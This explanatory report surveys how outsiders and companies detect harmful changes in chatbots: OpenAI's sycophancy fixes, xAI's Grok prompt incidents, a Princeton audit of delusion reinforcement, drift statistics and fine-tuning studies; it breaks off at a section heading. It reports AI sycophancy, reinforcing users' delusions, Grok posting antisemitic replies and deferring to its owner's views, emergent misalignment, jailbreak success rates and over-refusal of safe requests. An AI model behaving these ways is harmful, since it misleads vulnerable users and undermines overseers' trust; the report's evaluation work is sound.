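OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over behavioural problems even when the metrics look good. It also promised to give spot checks more weight, improve its offline and A/B tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch in an "alpha" phase, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI admitted that it had not given enough attention to the growing use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

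The clearest evidence of reform is OpenAI's work on sycophancy in GPT-5, the model that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. During training, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of messages, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model (lower is better). In early A/B tests, a random sample of replies showed 69% less sycophancy for free users and 75% less for paying users. These A/B tests measured sycophancy directly, unlike the tests of HH. Independent testers also judged GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o.

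Experts interviewed by Fortune (2025) had warned that small, targeted fixes would not be enough and that developers would have to change how they train models. GPT-5's new reward signal was such a change, but *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that training against obvious flattery may produce a subtler kind that users don't notice. OpenAI's figures cannot rule this out, because they count only the flattery that a grader detects.

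Later system cards cover related dangers in more depth. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports long test conversations with simulated users on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports such conversations. However, the safety section for GPT-5.5 Instant has no separate score for sycophancy. A test of emotional reliance might detect a chatbot that encourages a lonely user to depend on it, but it would not detect one that praises a bad business plan.

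The same card shows how OpenAI now handles conflicting results. GPT-5.5 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance in the simulated conversations, though the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI then reviewed its online experiments, saw no increase in undesirable replies and released the model. As in April 2025, it gave good results from real users more weight than a doubt from testing, but this time it had checked whether the replies were safe as well as whether people liked them.

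Evidence for the other promises is mixed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August 15 and October 3, 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model, so at least one update to an existing model came with published safety results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, which is the closest it comes to an alpha phase, but these partners may use the model very differently from ordinary volunteers. Outsiders would find it difficult to verify the promise to block launches when experts have doubts, because a blocked launch leaves little public trace. The commercial pressure remained. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

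*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's most ambitious new check, which simulates a model's launch. Engineers take recent conversations from users who allow this use, remove identifying details, delete the old model's last reply and have the new model write another. AI judges then count the bad replies. Since HH flattered people in ordinary conversations, this check would probably have exposed the problem if OpenAI had told the judges to look for flattery. The 20 categories OpenAI tracks this way still don't include sycophancy by name, although they do include emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusions.

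*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compared such forecasts with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5 models. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5. The rate of some type of disallowed content changed by at least that factor in 13 cases. The forecasts got the direction of the change right in 12 of them, while OpenAI's older tests, built from difficult prompts, got it right in seven.

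The forecasts were much worse for the faults most like those of April 2025. Before GPT-5.4, the measured rate of replies that encouraged unhealthy emotional reliance was 12.6 per 100,000. The rehearsal predicted that it would fall to 10.6, but it rose to 32.1 after release. The rate of replies that reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs was predicted to fall from 3.5 to 3.1, but it rose to 5.2. Across all 20 categories, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that the rates would stay the same. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, which engineers may be able to reduce. The rehearsal also generates only one new reply per conversation, so it can't reproduce an exchange in which a chatbot's praise and a user's confidence reinforce each other over many messages.

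## Grok's prompt changes of May and July 2025

The GPT-4o update changed the model's weights, which requires training. Editing a system prompt takes minutes, so OpenAI used a prompt change as its emergency fix. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, prompt changes twice made the chatbot Grok less safe within hours. Grok inserted claims of "white genocide" into unrelated replies in May 2025 and praised Hitler in July.

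Both incidents involved the version of Grok that replies publicly on the social network X. Users can tag @grok in a post, often to ask whether something is true, and the bot answers with a short post. A bad reply is therefore visible to anyone, unlike bad advice in a private chat.

### Two unapproved edits

xAI let users read Grok's system prompt, and in February they had already found an instruction in it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*). The company reversed it once users pointed it out. Babuschkin took this as a sign that the system was working, but the incident also showed that one person acting alone could change the instructions of a public service.

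At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, someone at xAI again edited the prompt of the Grok bot on X to make it give a specific response on a political topic. When people then asked about a baseball player's salary, cuts to Medicaid or a streaming service's new name, Grok brought up the unfounded claim that white South Africans are victims of a genocide. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that this lasted a few hours.

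xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then called the edit an "unauthorized modification". According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the company admitted that someone had circumvented its review process but did not name the person. Many of the replies had also been deleted. Grok described the new instruction to one user, but a chatbot's account of its own prompt is unreliable.

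### How old instructions came back

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI deliberately changed Grok's published prompt, instructing it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". By the morning of July 8, users were complaining of a rightward tilt (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*).

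By then a second, accidental change was live. At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated code "upstream" of the bot, and the update added retired instructions to the model's input. The model itself did not change. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled the bot on X at about 3:13 PM that day, some 16 hours after the update.

Engineers then tested the instructions to find out which ones were responsible. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three that xAI blamed:

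- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply like a human, "keep it engaging" and avoid repeating what the post already said.

A bot told to reflect the tone of the posts would write friendly replies in a friendly thread and hateful ones in a hateful thread, and the line about causing offence removes a reason to hold back. According to xAI, the instructions led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread.

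*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes an exchange that fits this account. A troll account with a Jewish surname had insulted children killed in a Texas flood. When a user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", Grok accepted the premise and named Hitler. Because Grok's replies also became part of the thread, each one could have influenced the tone of the next.

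Reasonable evidence suggests that the cause was the bot's configuration. The private version of Grok reportedly behaved normally, and xAI said that no other service using its models was affected. But xAI did not publish its test results, and the retired instructions can't explain everything, because *No, Grok, No*, a post by the blogger thezvi, describes antisemitic replies about Hollywood from the holiday weekend, before the July 7 update. The post also quotes an observer who noticed that a recent edit had removed warnings to treat X posts and search results with caution. If so, a deliberate change may have made Grok more likely to accept what it read, just before it was accidentally instructed to imitate the people it was answering.

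### Who noticed first

| Incident | What changed | Who noticed | Duration | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | An employee edited the prompt | Users who read the prompt | Brief, exact time unknown | xAI reversed the edit |
| May | Someone bypassed review and edited the prompt | Users who saw irrelevant replies | A few hours | xAI explained the edit the next day and promised safeguards |
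| July | A code update added old instructions | Users and, according to xAI, its staff | 16 hours | xAI disabled the bot, deleted the instructions and tested it again |

xAI gave two accounts of how it learned of the July problem. In its first public message, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), it said that it had acted "since being made aware of the content" and credited X's users. It later said that its staff had seen the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and immediately begun investigating. Even if they noticed only at noon, Grok stayed online for another three hours. Switching the bot off before looking for the cause would have prevented some of the worst posts.

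Users could detect these faults because the replies were bizarre and public. If someone added "keep the user feeling positive" to the prompt of a private health chatbot, its answers might become falsely reassuring without anybody noticing.

### The safeguards promised in May

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised checks to prevent employees from editing the prompt without review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that xAI would set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed. The July incident tested these safeguards less than eight weeks later.

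Publishing Grok's prompts failed to give the public an accurate record of them. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about not being afraid to offend appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts. The retired instructions may have been older than the public collection, which would explain why the line is missing, but anyone who read the collection on July 8 would still have had the wrong text. Willison blamed xAI's practice of updating the collection by hand and recommended publishing each new prompt automatically. The blogger Gruber (2025) noted that xAI had made publishing its prompts the main reason to trust the company after May.

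The review of prompt edits may have worked as intended and still missed the fault, because nobody edited the prompt on July 7. A complete review would have to cover all the code that can add text to the model's input. A simpler safeguard is software that compares the final text sent to the model with the approved version and raises an alarm if they differ. xAI said it tests changes to the bot before releasing them, but the only tests of the whole bot it described are those it runs after connecting a new model. It did not say which tests, if any, it had run on the July 7 code update.

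It is harder to judge whether xAI kept its promise of round-the-clock monitoring. In July it said that "technical staff" monitored the bot, but didn't mention a round-the-clock team. The update went live late at night and staff noticed the replies in the morning, so either there was no night shift, or it missed the problem, or it had little to see before the worst posts began.

After the July incident, xAI deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the system that had added them, and published a new prompt for the bot. It also reran simulations of the threads that had produced the offensive replies, in effect using them as a small regression set. xAI said it had added more monitoring and more checks before release.

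### What outsiders can learn from a published prompt

A dated collection of prompts lets outsiders see when a company changed its instructions. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line from Grok's published prompt on July 8. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that a week later xAI restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

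Outsiders can also test old prompts. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through the API, using the prompts that xAI had published at different times. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer with the May 16 prompt but said with the July 6 prompt that the left was associated with more incidents. By July 11, the updates had moved more than half the answers to the right and about a third to the left, according to FlowingData (2025). Such a test reproduces the public bot only if the published prompt is complete and the API uses the same model. The published files could not have been used to reproduce the bot of July 8.

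Some behaviour comes from the model rather than from any prompt. Grok 4, released on July 9, often searched X for Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as abortion or immigration. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) explains that nothing in its published prompt told it to do this. The model apparently reasoned that since xAI had built it, it should agree with the company or its owner. xAI said it was working on a fix to the model itself, then on July 15 added a prompt instruction to rely on independent analysis. People discovered the behaviour by testing Grok and reading its search logs.

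A published prompt may also be only part of the full text. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared five prompts that Anthropic had published for its Claude models with leaked versions. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Safety rules made up about 35% of the words in the published prompts but only 9% in the leaked ones, which consisted mostly of instructions for using tools. Nobody has verified the leaks, and a fairly crude program sorted the text into categories. But if the leaks are accurate, a reader of the official prompts sees most of the behavioural rules and little of the other text.

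*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on system-level instructions and found contradictory claims about how reliably models follow them. Some studies reported fewer unsafe replies when the prompt stated explicit values, while others found that models stayed unsafe despite direct safety instructions. The review warns that policies based on the text of prompts can create a "false sense of control".

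xAI is now called SpaceXAI, and its GitHub page still lists a public collection of prompts for the chat assistant and the bot on X. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website had exposed the instructions for its doctor and therapist personas. In October 2026 Musk said that a newer product, Grok Bot, would also use models from other companies, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). For a service like that, outsiders would need to know both the prompt and which model received it.

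### An experiment on prompt wording

The Grok incidents became known because they were extreme, so they can't show how much a typical prompt edit affects safety. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) measured the effect under controlled conditions. The study gave 13 models the same test requests under eight types of system prompt, such as instructions to answer directly, refuse harmful requests or ask for clarification. Each type had a vague version, an explicit version and an explicit version with a rule for uncertain cases. The experiment produced about 2.4 million usable responses.

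A prompt can make a model refuse more dangerous requests in two ways. The model may get better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, or it may simply refuse more of everything. To separate these effects, Gupta and Tanwisuth used two measures from signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

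*H* is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, and *F* is the share of safe requests it refuses. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d′* means the model distinguishes the two kinds of request better, and a lower *c* means it refuses more readily.

The prompts mainly changed *c*, which averaged 0.553 when the prompt asked for direct answers and 0.302 when it asked for refusals. All 13 models shifted in the same direction. The effect on *d′* was smaller and varied from model to model. If *d′* stays at 2.4, close to the study's average, lowering *c* from 0.553 to 0.302 raises the share of unsafe requests refused from about 74% to 82%, but also the share of safe requests refused from about 4% to 7%.

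More precise wording had a similar effect. *c* fell from 0.506 with the vague prompts to 0.363 with prompts that included a rule for uncertain cases, while *d′* hardly changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. A deployer who adds a strict safety rule to a health chatbot should therefore retest it on harmless questions as well as dangerous ones, because the rule may stop it from answering questions about a normal dose of paracetamol.

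Prompts also changed how models responded when they did not refuse. When the prompt asked models to seek clarification, 47.4% of responses did so, compared with 32.3% under the other prompts. Prompts that asked for safe alternatives raised the share of responses that offered them from 2.8% to 6.8%.

These effects are much milder than what happened to Grok, but every prompt in the experiment asked for something sensible, and none told the model to cause offence or imitate an angry user. The evidence is weaker for the most advanced models, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the other models in the refusal analysis. A small language model labelled the responses, and one person checked a limited sample of the labels. The tests left out conversation history, so they could not measure how a prompt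 works in a long, hostile thread like those in which Grok praised Hitler.

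## Outside tests of ChatGPT under an unchanged model name

Researchers outside an AI company usually test its models through the API, as The New York Times did with Grok, because a program can send thousands of messages that way cheaply. But most people use the chat product, where the same model may behave differently. The company can also change the model behind an API name without telling testers. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found signs of both problems in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. GPT-4o was much more harmful through the API than in ChatGPT, and GPT-5 went from mostly harmful to mostly protective behaviour within two months under the same API name.

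### Design of the Princeton audit

The Princeton-led audit used 14 opening messages. Five suggest mania or psychosis, five raise conspiracy theories, and four invite open-ended speculation, for example about whether the chatbot is conscious. In one, a user who has slept for two hours reports that elevators twice stopped at the floor he was thinking of, and asks for a list of tasks to match his energy.

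The language model Kimi K2 played the user for 20 turns. Its instructions described a trusting "seeker" who could be led into delusional thinking but should not start it. The team ran every opening with both GPT-4o and GPT-5, once in the chat product and once through the API, for a total of 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. In the chat product, research assistants pasted each message by hand into new paid accounts. They used temporary chats so that one conversation could not influence the next. For the API, the team used the aliases chatgpt-4o-latest and gpt-5-chat-latest, which OpenAI offered so that outsiders could test the models then running in ChatGPT.

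Two research assistants and an AI judge (a pinned version of GPT-5) graded each reply for eight behaviours. The four positive ones were pushing back, calming the conversation, steering it to safer topics and referring the user to outside help. The four negative ones were sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice. Graders gave each instance a strength from 1 (mild) to 3 (strong). The score for a behaviour is its average total strength per reply:

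$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{14}\sum_{c=1}^{14}\left(\frac{1}{20}\sum_{t=1}^{20} s_{c,t}\right)$$

Here *s* is the summed strength of the behaviour in reply *t* of conversation *c*. A score of 2 can mean that every reply contains two mild instances or one moderate instance.

### Chat product versus API

These are the human graders' average scores:

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, chat | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, chat |
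|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Escalation | 3.01 | 1.73 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All positive | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referral to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o's negative behaviours were nearly twice as intense through the API as in the chat product, and its positive ones were about an eighth as intense. Through the API, it almost never referred the user to help. The gap narrowed as the conversations went on, and after turn 15 GPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated about as much in the chat product as through the API, so whatever made the chat product safer seems to have lost its effect.

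GPT-5 did slightly worse in the chat product. A rough check using the standard errors that Kirgis and colleagues report suggests that GPT-4o's gap in negative behaviour, 5.3 points with a standard error of about 2, is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5's gap is 0.3 points with a standard error of about 0.8, which could easily be chance. Someone who tested only through the API would have exaggerated the danger of GPT-4o but may have given GPT-5 too much credit for positive behaviour, so no fixed correction can turn API results into results for the chat product.

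The audit can't identify the cause of the difference. ChatGPT adds its own system prompt, tools and safety filters, and may run a differently trained or compressed copy of the model. OpenAI had also announced that it might route sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to other models, and Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that this happened in the API. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed real users' transcripts to GPT-4o, and it behaved better than it had in most of the original chats. Product features missing from the replays may partly explain why.

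### GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the chat product

In the chat product, GPT-5's negative behaviours were about a third as intense as GPT-4o's. Escalation fell to a sixth of its former level, but sycophancy only halved. Kirgis and colleagues describe the remaining sycophancy as nearly one instance per reply, but the true number was probably lower because the score counts a strong instance three times.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help about equally often overall, but at different points in the conversation. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's started low and rose until near the end. Reporting only the average would have hidden GPT-4o's decline as the user persisted.

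GPT-4o's results also varied by subject. Its positive behaviours outweighed the negative ones in three of the five conversations about mania or psychosis, but in none of the five about conspiracies. In one conversation about vaccines, it offered to write a fictional whistleblower memo about tampered vials.

A simulated user can't show whether a referral works. In one conversation, Kimi K2 played the user and GPT-5 repeatedly urged it to seek help. Kimi K2 eventually wrote that it had called a crisis line, then that it was in an ambulance, then in hospital, all while still chatting. GPT-5 responded as if this were true. A real person in that state might have ignored the advice or closed the app.

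### How reliable the grades are

The two human graders agreed only moderately. Across all eight behaviours, the correlation between their scores for the same reply was 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. It rose to 0.52 when Kirgis and colleagues added up the positive and negative behaviours separately. The correlation was 0.68 for referrals to help, which are easy to recognise, and 0.09 for harmful advice. The finding about the timing of referrals therefore uses a fairly reliable measure. One grader often saw harmful advice or escalation where the other saw a reinforced delusion.

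Each combination of model and route produced 280 replies, and averaging over them removes much of this random disagreement, but not a bias that both graders share. The research assistants' notes compare the models by name, so they evidently knew which one they were grading and may have expected GPT-5 to do better. This is less of a concern because the AI judge, which received only the transcript, agreed with them on whether positive or negative behaviour dominated in each of the four conditions.

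The sample is a bigger limitation. Each condition had only 14 conversations, all with the same type of simulated user, which the team had not calibrated against real people. The tests also used temporary chats, which exclude ChatGPT's memory, a feature that Kirgis and colleagues suspect makes delusions worse. The large differences between the models are credible, but the exact ratios could change considerably with other openings or longer conversations.

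### The reversal between August and October 2025

Kirgis and colleagues looked for drift by comparing their API results from early October with results from mid-August, shortly after GPT-5's launch. The August results came from Spiral-Bench, a test created by Sam Paech, one of the audit's co-authors. Spiral-Bench has 30 simulated conversations of 20 turns each, also with Kimi K2 as the user (The Decoder, *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*). The comparison used only the 14 openings that the audit had taken from this set.

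In August, the model behind gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed under the same model name.

Something other than the model could also have changed between Paech's runs and the audit's. The settings may have differed, Kimi K2 might have played the user differently, or the AI judge might have graded differently. GPT-4o is a partial control because its API scores stayed about the same. If the simulated user had become harder to mislead or the judge more lenient, GPT-4o's scores should have improved too.

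This control has weaknesses. GPT-4o behaved so badly through the API that a moderate change in the judge's standards might hardly have affected its scores. Its API name was also an alias, so OpenAI could have changed GPT-4o too. A difference in settings might also have affected only GPT-5. But none of these possibilities easily explains a complete reversal, so a real change in GPT-5 remains the best explanation.

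The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction, because both tenfold ratios come from the AI judge. When people graded the October conversations, positive behaviour was ahead by a factor of only 2.6 (5.05 against 1.95). Kirgis and colleagues report no human grades for August, when people might also have found a smaller imbalance.

A likely cause, which the audit doesn't mention, is an update that OpenAI made on October 3. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, to recognise distress, calm conversations and point people to crisis services. OpenAI then compared the August 15 and October 3 versions on difficult cases involving delusions, psychosis or mania. The share of replies that broke none of its rules rose from 27% to 93%. OpenAI had built these cases around its existing models' failures, which made the old version look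 worse than it was in ordinary use, but the audit also found an improvement. The API alias was meant to follow ChatGPT, so it probably received the same update. The audit gives no exact test dates, so this explanation isn't certain.

If this explanation is right, OpenAI announced the change to ChatGPT users in the release notes but did not tell people testing through the API. Its API changelog has no entry for gpt-5-chat-latest between August and October 2025. The update made the model safer, but an update that made it less safe could have reached API customers with as little notice. If the August results had been published in October, they would have described a model that was no longer available under that name.

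### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Two years earlier, many users had complained that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. OpenAI offered both versions of each model through its API, so the researchers could test them side by side, which the Princeton team could not do with GPT-5.

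Out of 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly, GPT-4 answered 21 in March and 5 in June, while GPT-3.5's count rose from 2 to 8. When the researchers added a popular jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety rules), the share GPT-4 answered fell from 78% to 31%, but GPT-3.5 still answered 96% in June.

More attention went to a fall in GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime numbers from composite ones, from 84% to 51%, hardly better than guessing. The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that the study's first version had tested only primes. When the critics tried composite numbers, the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "composite". They concluded that the model's default guess had changed and that neither model could really do the task.

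Chen and colleagues' revised study, the source of the 84% and 51%, included 500 composite numbers, and the March model got most of them right. The critics' apparently contradictory results came from tests that excluded composites with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about 95% have such a factor. The March model could therefore recognise an even number or a multiple of five while still guessing on hard cases.

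The June model also usually didn't follow the instruction to reason step by step. The average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. Without that instruction, the March model scored only 60% and the June model 51%, so most of the decline came from the June model not writing out its reasoning. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered also fell, from 52% to 10%, because the June model wrapped them in formatting marks. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs worked, compared with 52% in March.

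These results support the critics' main point, that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very hard to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general. A change in behaviour alone is serious enough to matter for safety monitoring, because a model able to provide a crisis line's number helps a user in distress only if it does so.

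Chen and colleagues also checked for chance variation, which the Princeton audit did not. They ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice on a set of opinion questions, and 2.8% of answers differed between runs for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of answers changed, far more than chance variation would produce. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that neither study states how small a change its method could detect.

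### Model equality testing

A tester who only wants to know whether a model has changed can compare its outputs statistically, without deciding which behaviours to grade. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a method:

1. Collect about ten replies to each of 25 prompts from a trusted reference, such as a copy of the model that the tester runs.
2. Collect the same number from the API, using the same settings.
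3. Measure how similar the replies to each prompt are within each set and between the two sets.
4. Shuffle the replies between the sets many times and repeat the measurement. If the real difference exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, the two sources probably differ.

The simplest effective measure of similarity, *k*, counts the positions at which two replies contain the same character or token. The test combines these counts into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

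$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(q,q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)]$$

Here *p* and *p′* are two replies from the reference, and *q* and *q′* are two from the API. As an invented example, suppose two replies match at 20 positions on average when they come from the same set and at 14 when they come from different sets. The distance is then 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If the same model produced both sets, the expected distance would be zero.

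In simulations, Gao and colleagues altered models by compressing them or adding a hidden watermark to their text. Their test detected the typical alteration 77.4% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%. It also detected light retraining more than half the time, even when the models were retrained on computer code and tested with prompts from Wikipedia. The team then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per test. Eleven services produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and some differed as much as if the provider had substituted another model.

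The method is harder to use on ChatGPT because it needs a reference. Anyone can download Llama, but OpenAI doesn't release the weights of its GPT-5 models, so a tester needs replies that someone saved from the same API before the change. Resellers are easier to check because the official API can serve as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three unofficial services and found that one service's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave statistically different answers from the real models. According to the study, passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the result covers only the sampled prompts.

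A positive result also doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters. Using replies saved in August 2025, the test would probably have flagged gpt-5-chat-latest in October, but it would also have flagged the model if it had become more dangerous. Among the Llama services, the distance was only moderately related to differences in coding accuracy. Gao and colleagues also used single prompts and short replies, so a similar test could miss a fault that appears only after 15 turns. Because the test is cheap, it makes most sense to run it weekly and repeat a slower audit like Princeton's when it detects a change.

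### What outsiders can and cannot verify

OpenAI now announces updates to ChatGPT's API aliases in its changelog. The entries give the date and the affected name but little or no detail about how the model's behaviour changed, so testers know when to repeat their tests but not what to look for.

Some changes affect only the chat product. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's reasoning time in ChatGPT and accidentally reduced the "Extended" setting too. It corrected the mistake on February 4, according to its release notes. Tests through the API might well have missed both changes, because these were ChatGPT settings.

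Outsiders also lack the company's data on real conversations. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model after less than a week because automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. An outside team can measure how a model answers a simulated user, but can't count how many real users received a harmful reply.

Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the Princeton audit. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-5 from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. According to its list of retired models, chatgpt-4o-latest shut down four days later and gpt-5-chat-latest on July 23. The pinned GPT-5 version that the audit used as its AI judge is due to shut down in December 2026. Chen and colleagues published all the prompts and model replies from their 2023 study, so other researchers can at least regrade those answers.

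## An experiment in measuring how much a model has drifted

If a model gives bad answers to 0.4% of testers' questions before an update and 0.9% after it, the rate has more than doubled, but the rise could be chance because a model's answers vary from run to run. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches computer science at Stanford University, addressed this problem in October 2026 in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He wanted a test of known precision, which the Princeton audit of ChatGPT had lacked. To find out what such a test could detect, he made two models worse by controlled amounts.

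### How many answers a comparison needs

With 1,000 answers from each version, rates of 0.4% and 0.9% correspond to four and nine bad answers. Two runs of an unchanged model with a true rate between those two would differ by at least five bad answers about 20% of the time.

Testers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the number of questions this takes. When all the answers are independent, it becomes

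$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The first *z* is 1.96 for a 5% risk of false alarm, and the second is 0.84 for 80% power. For the puzzle above,

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.004 \times 0.996 + 0.009 \times 0.991)}{0.005^2} \approx 4{,}050$$

The testers therefore need about 4,050 answers from each version. They would expect about 16 of the old version's answers and 36 of the new version's to be bad. Larger differences take far fewer answers to detect, about 200 per version for a rise from 10% to 20%.

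Paraphrases of one question do not give independent answers. If a tester asks in six ways whether a model would accept being shut down, a model that objects to one wording will probably object to the others. In the extreme case where all six wordings always get the same result, 4,050 answers give only as much information as 675 independent ones. In Kaplan's data, the similarity between paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, which would raise the number of answers needed to about 12,000.

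Miller found an even larger effect in a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he accounted for questions sharing a passage.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the best-known tests of drift, which has only eight questions. A tester can collect more replies, but they will still concern the same eight questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) adds that Betley's team picked the eight after seeing the results, because they showed interesting behaviour. The rate of bad answers was 20% on those eight questions but only 6% on 48 questions the team had chosen in advance.

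### How fine-tuning can weaken safety

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to specialise it. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure computer code. It then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by generating statements that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this side effect emergent misalignment.

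Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training, though usually less. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found this with ordinary, widely used datasets. The effect can be large if the data resemble harmful material. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models that process speech on harmless recordings selected for this resemblance. The success rate of attempts to get harmful answers rose from under 10% to as much as 87%.

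It is less clear how common emergent misalignment is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models fine-tuned on insecure code, only two, both very large, showed it in both training runs. Stopping training early would have avoided the misalignment in five of the seven affected runs while preserving at least 90% of the new skill.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found the effect more widely, even in a model with 4 billion weights. The study used 13 training sets, including wrong financial advice and sycophantic answers, and 3,202 test items. One recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, perhaps because the training method reached only part of its unusual architecture. Since the risk depends on both the model and the data, a deployer can't rely on somebody else's reassuring result.

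### Design of the experiment

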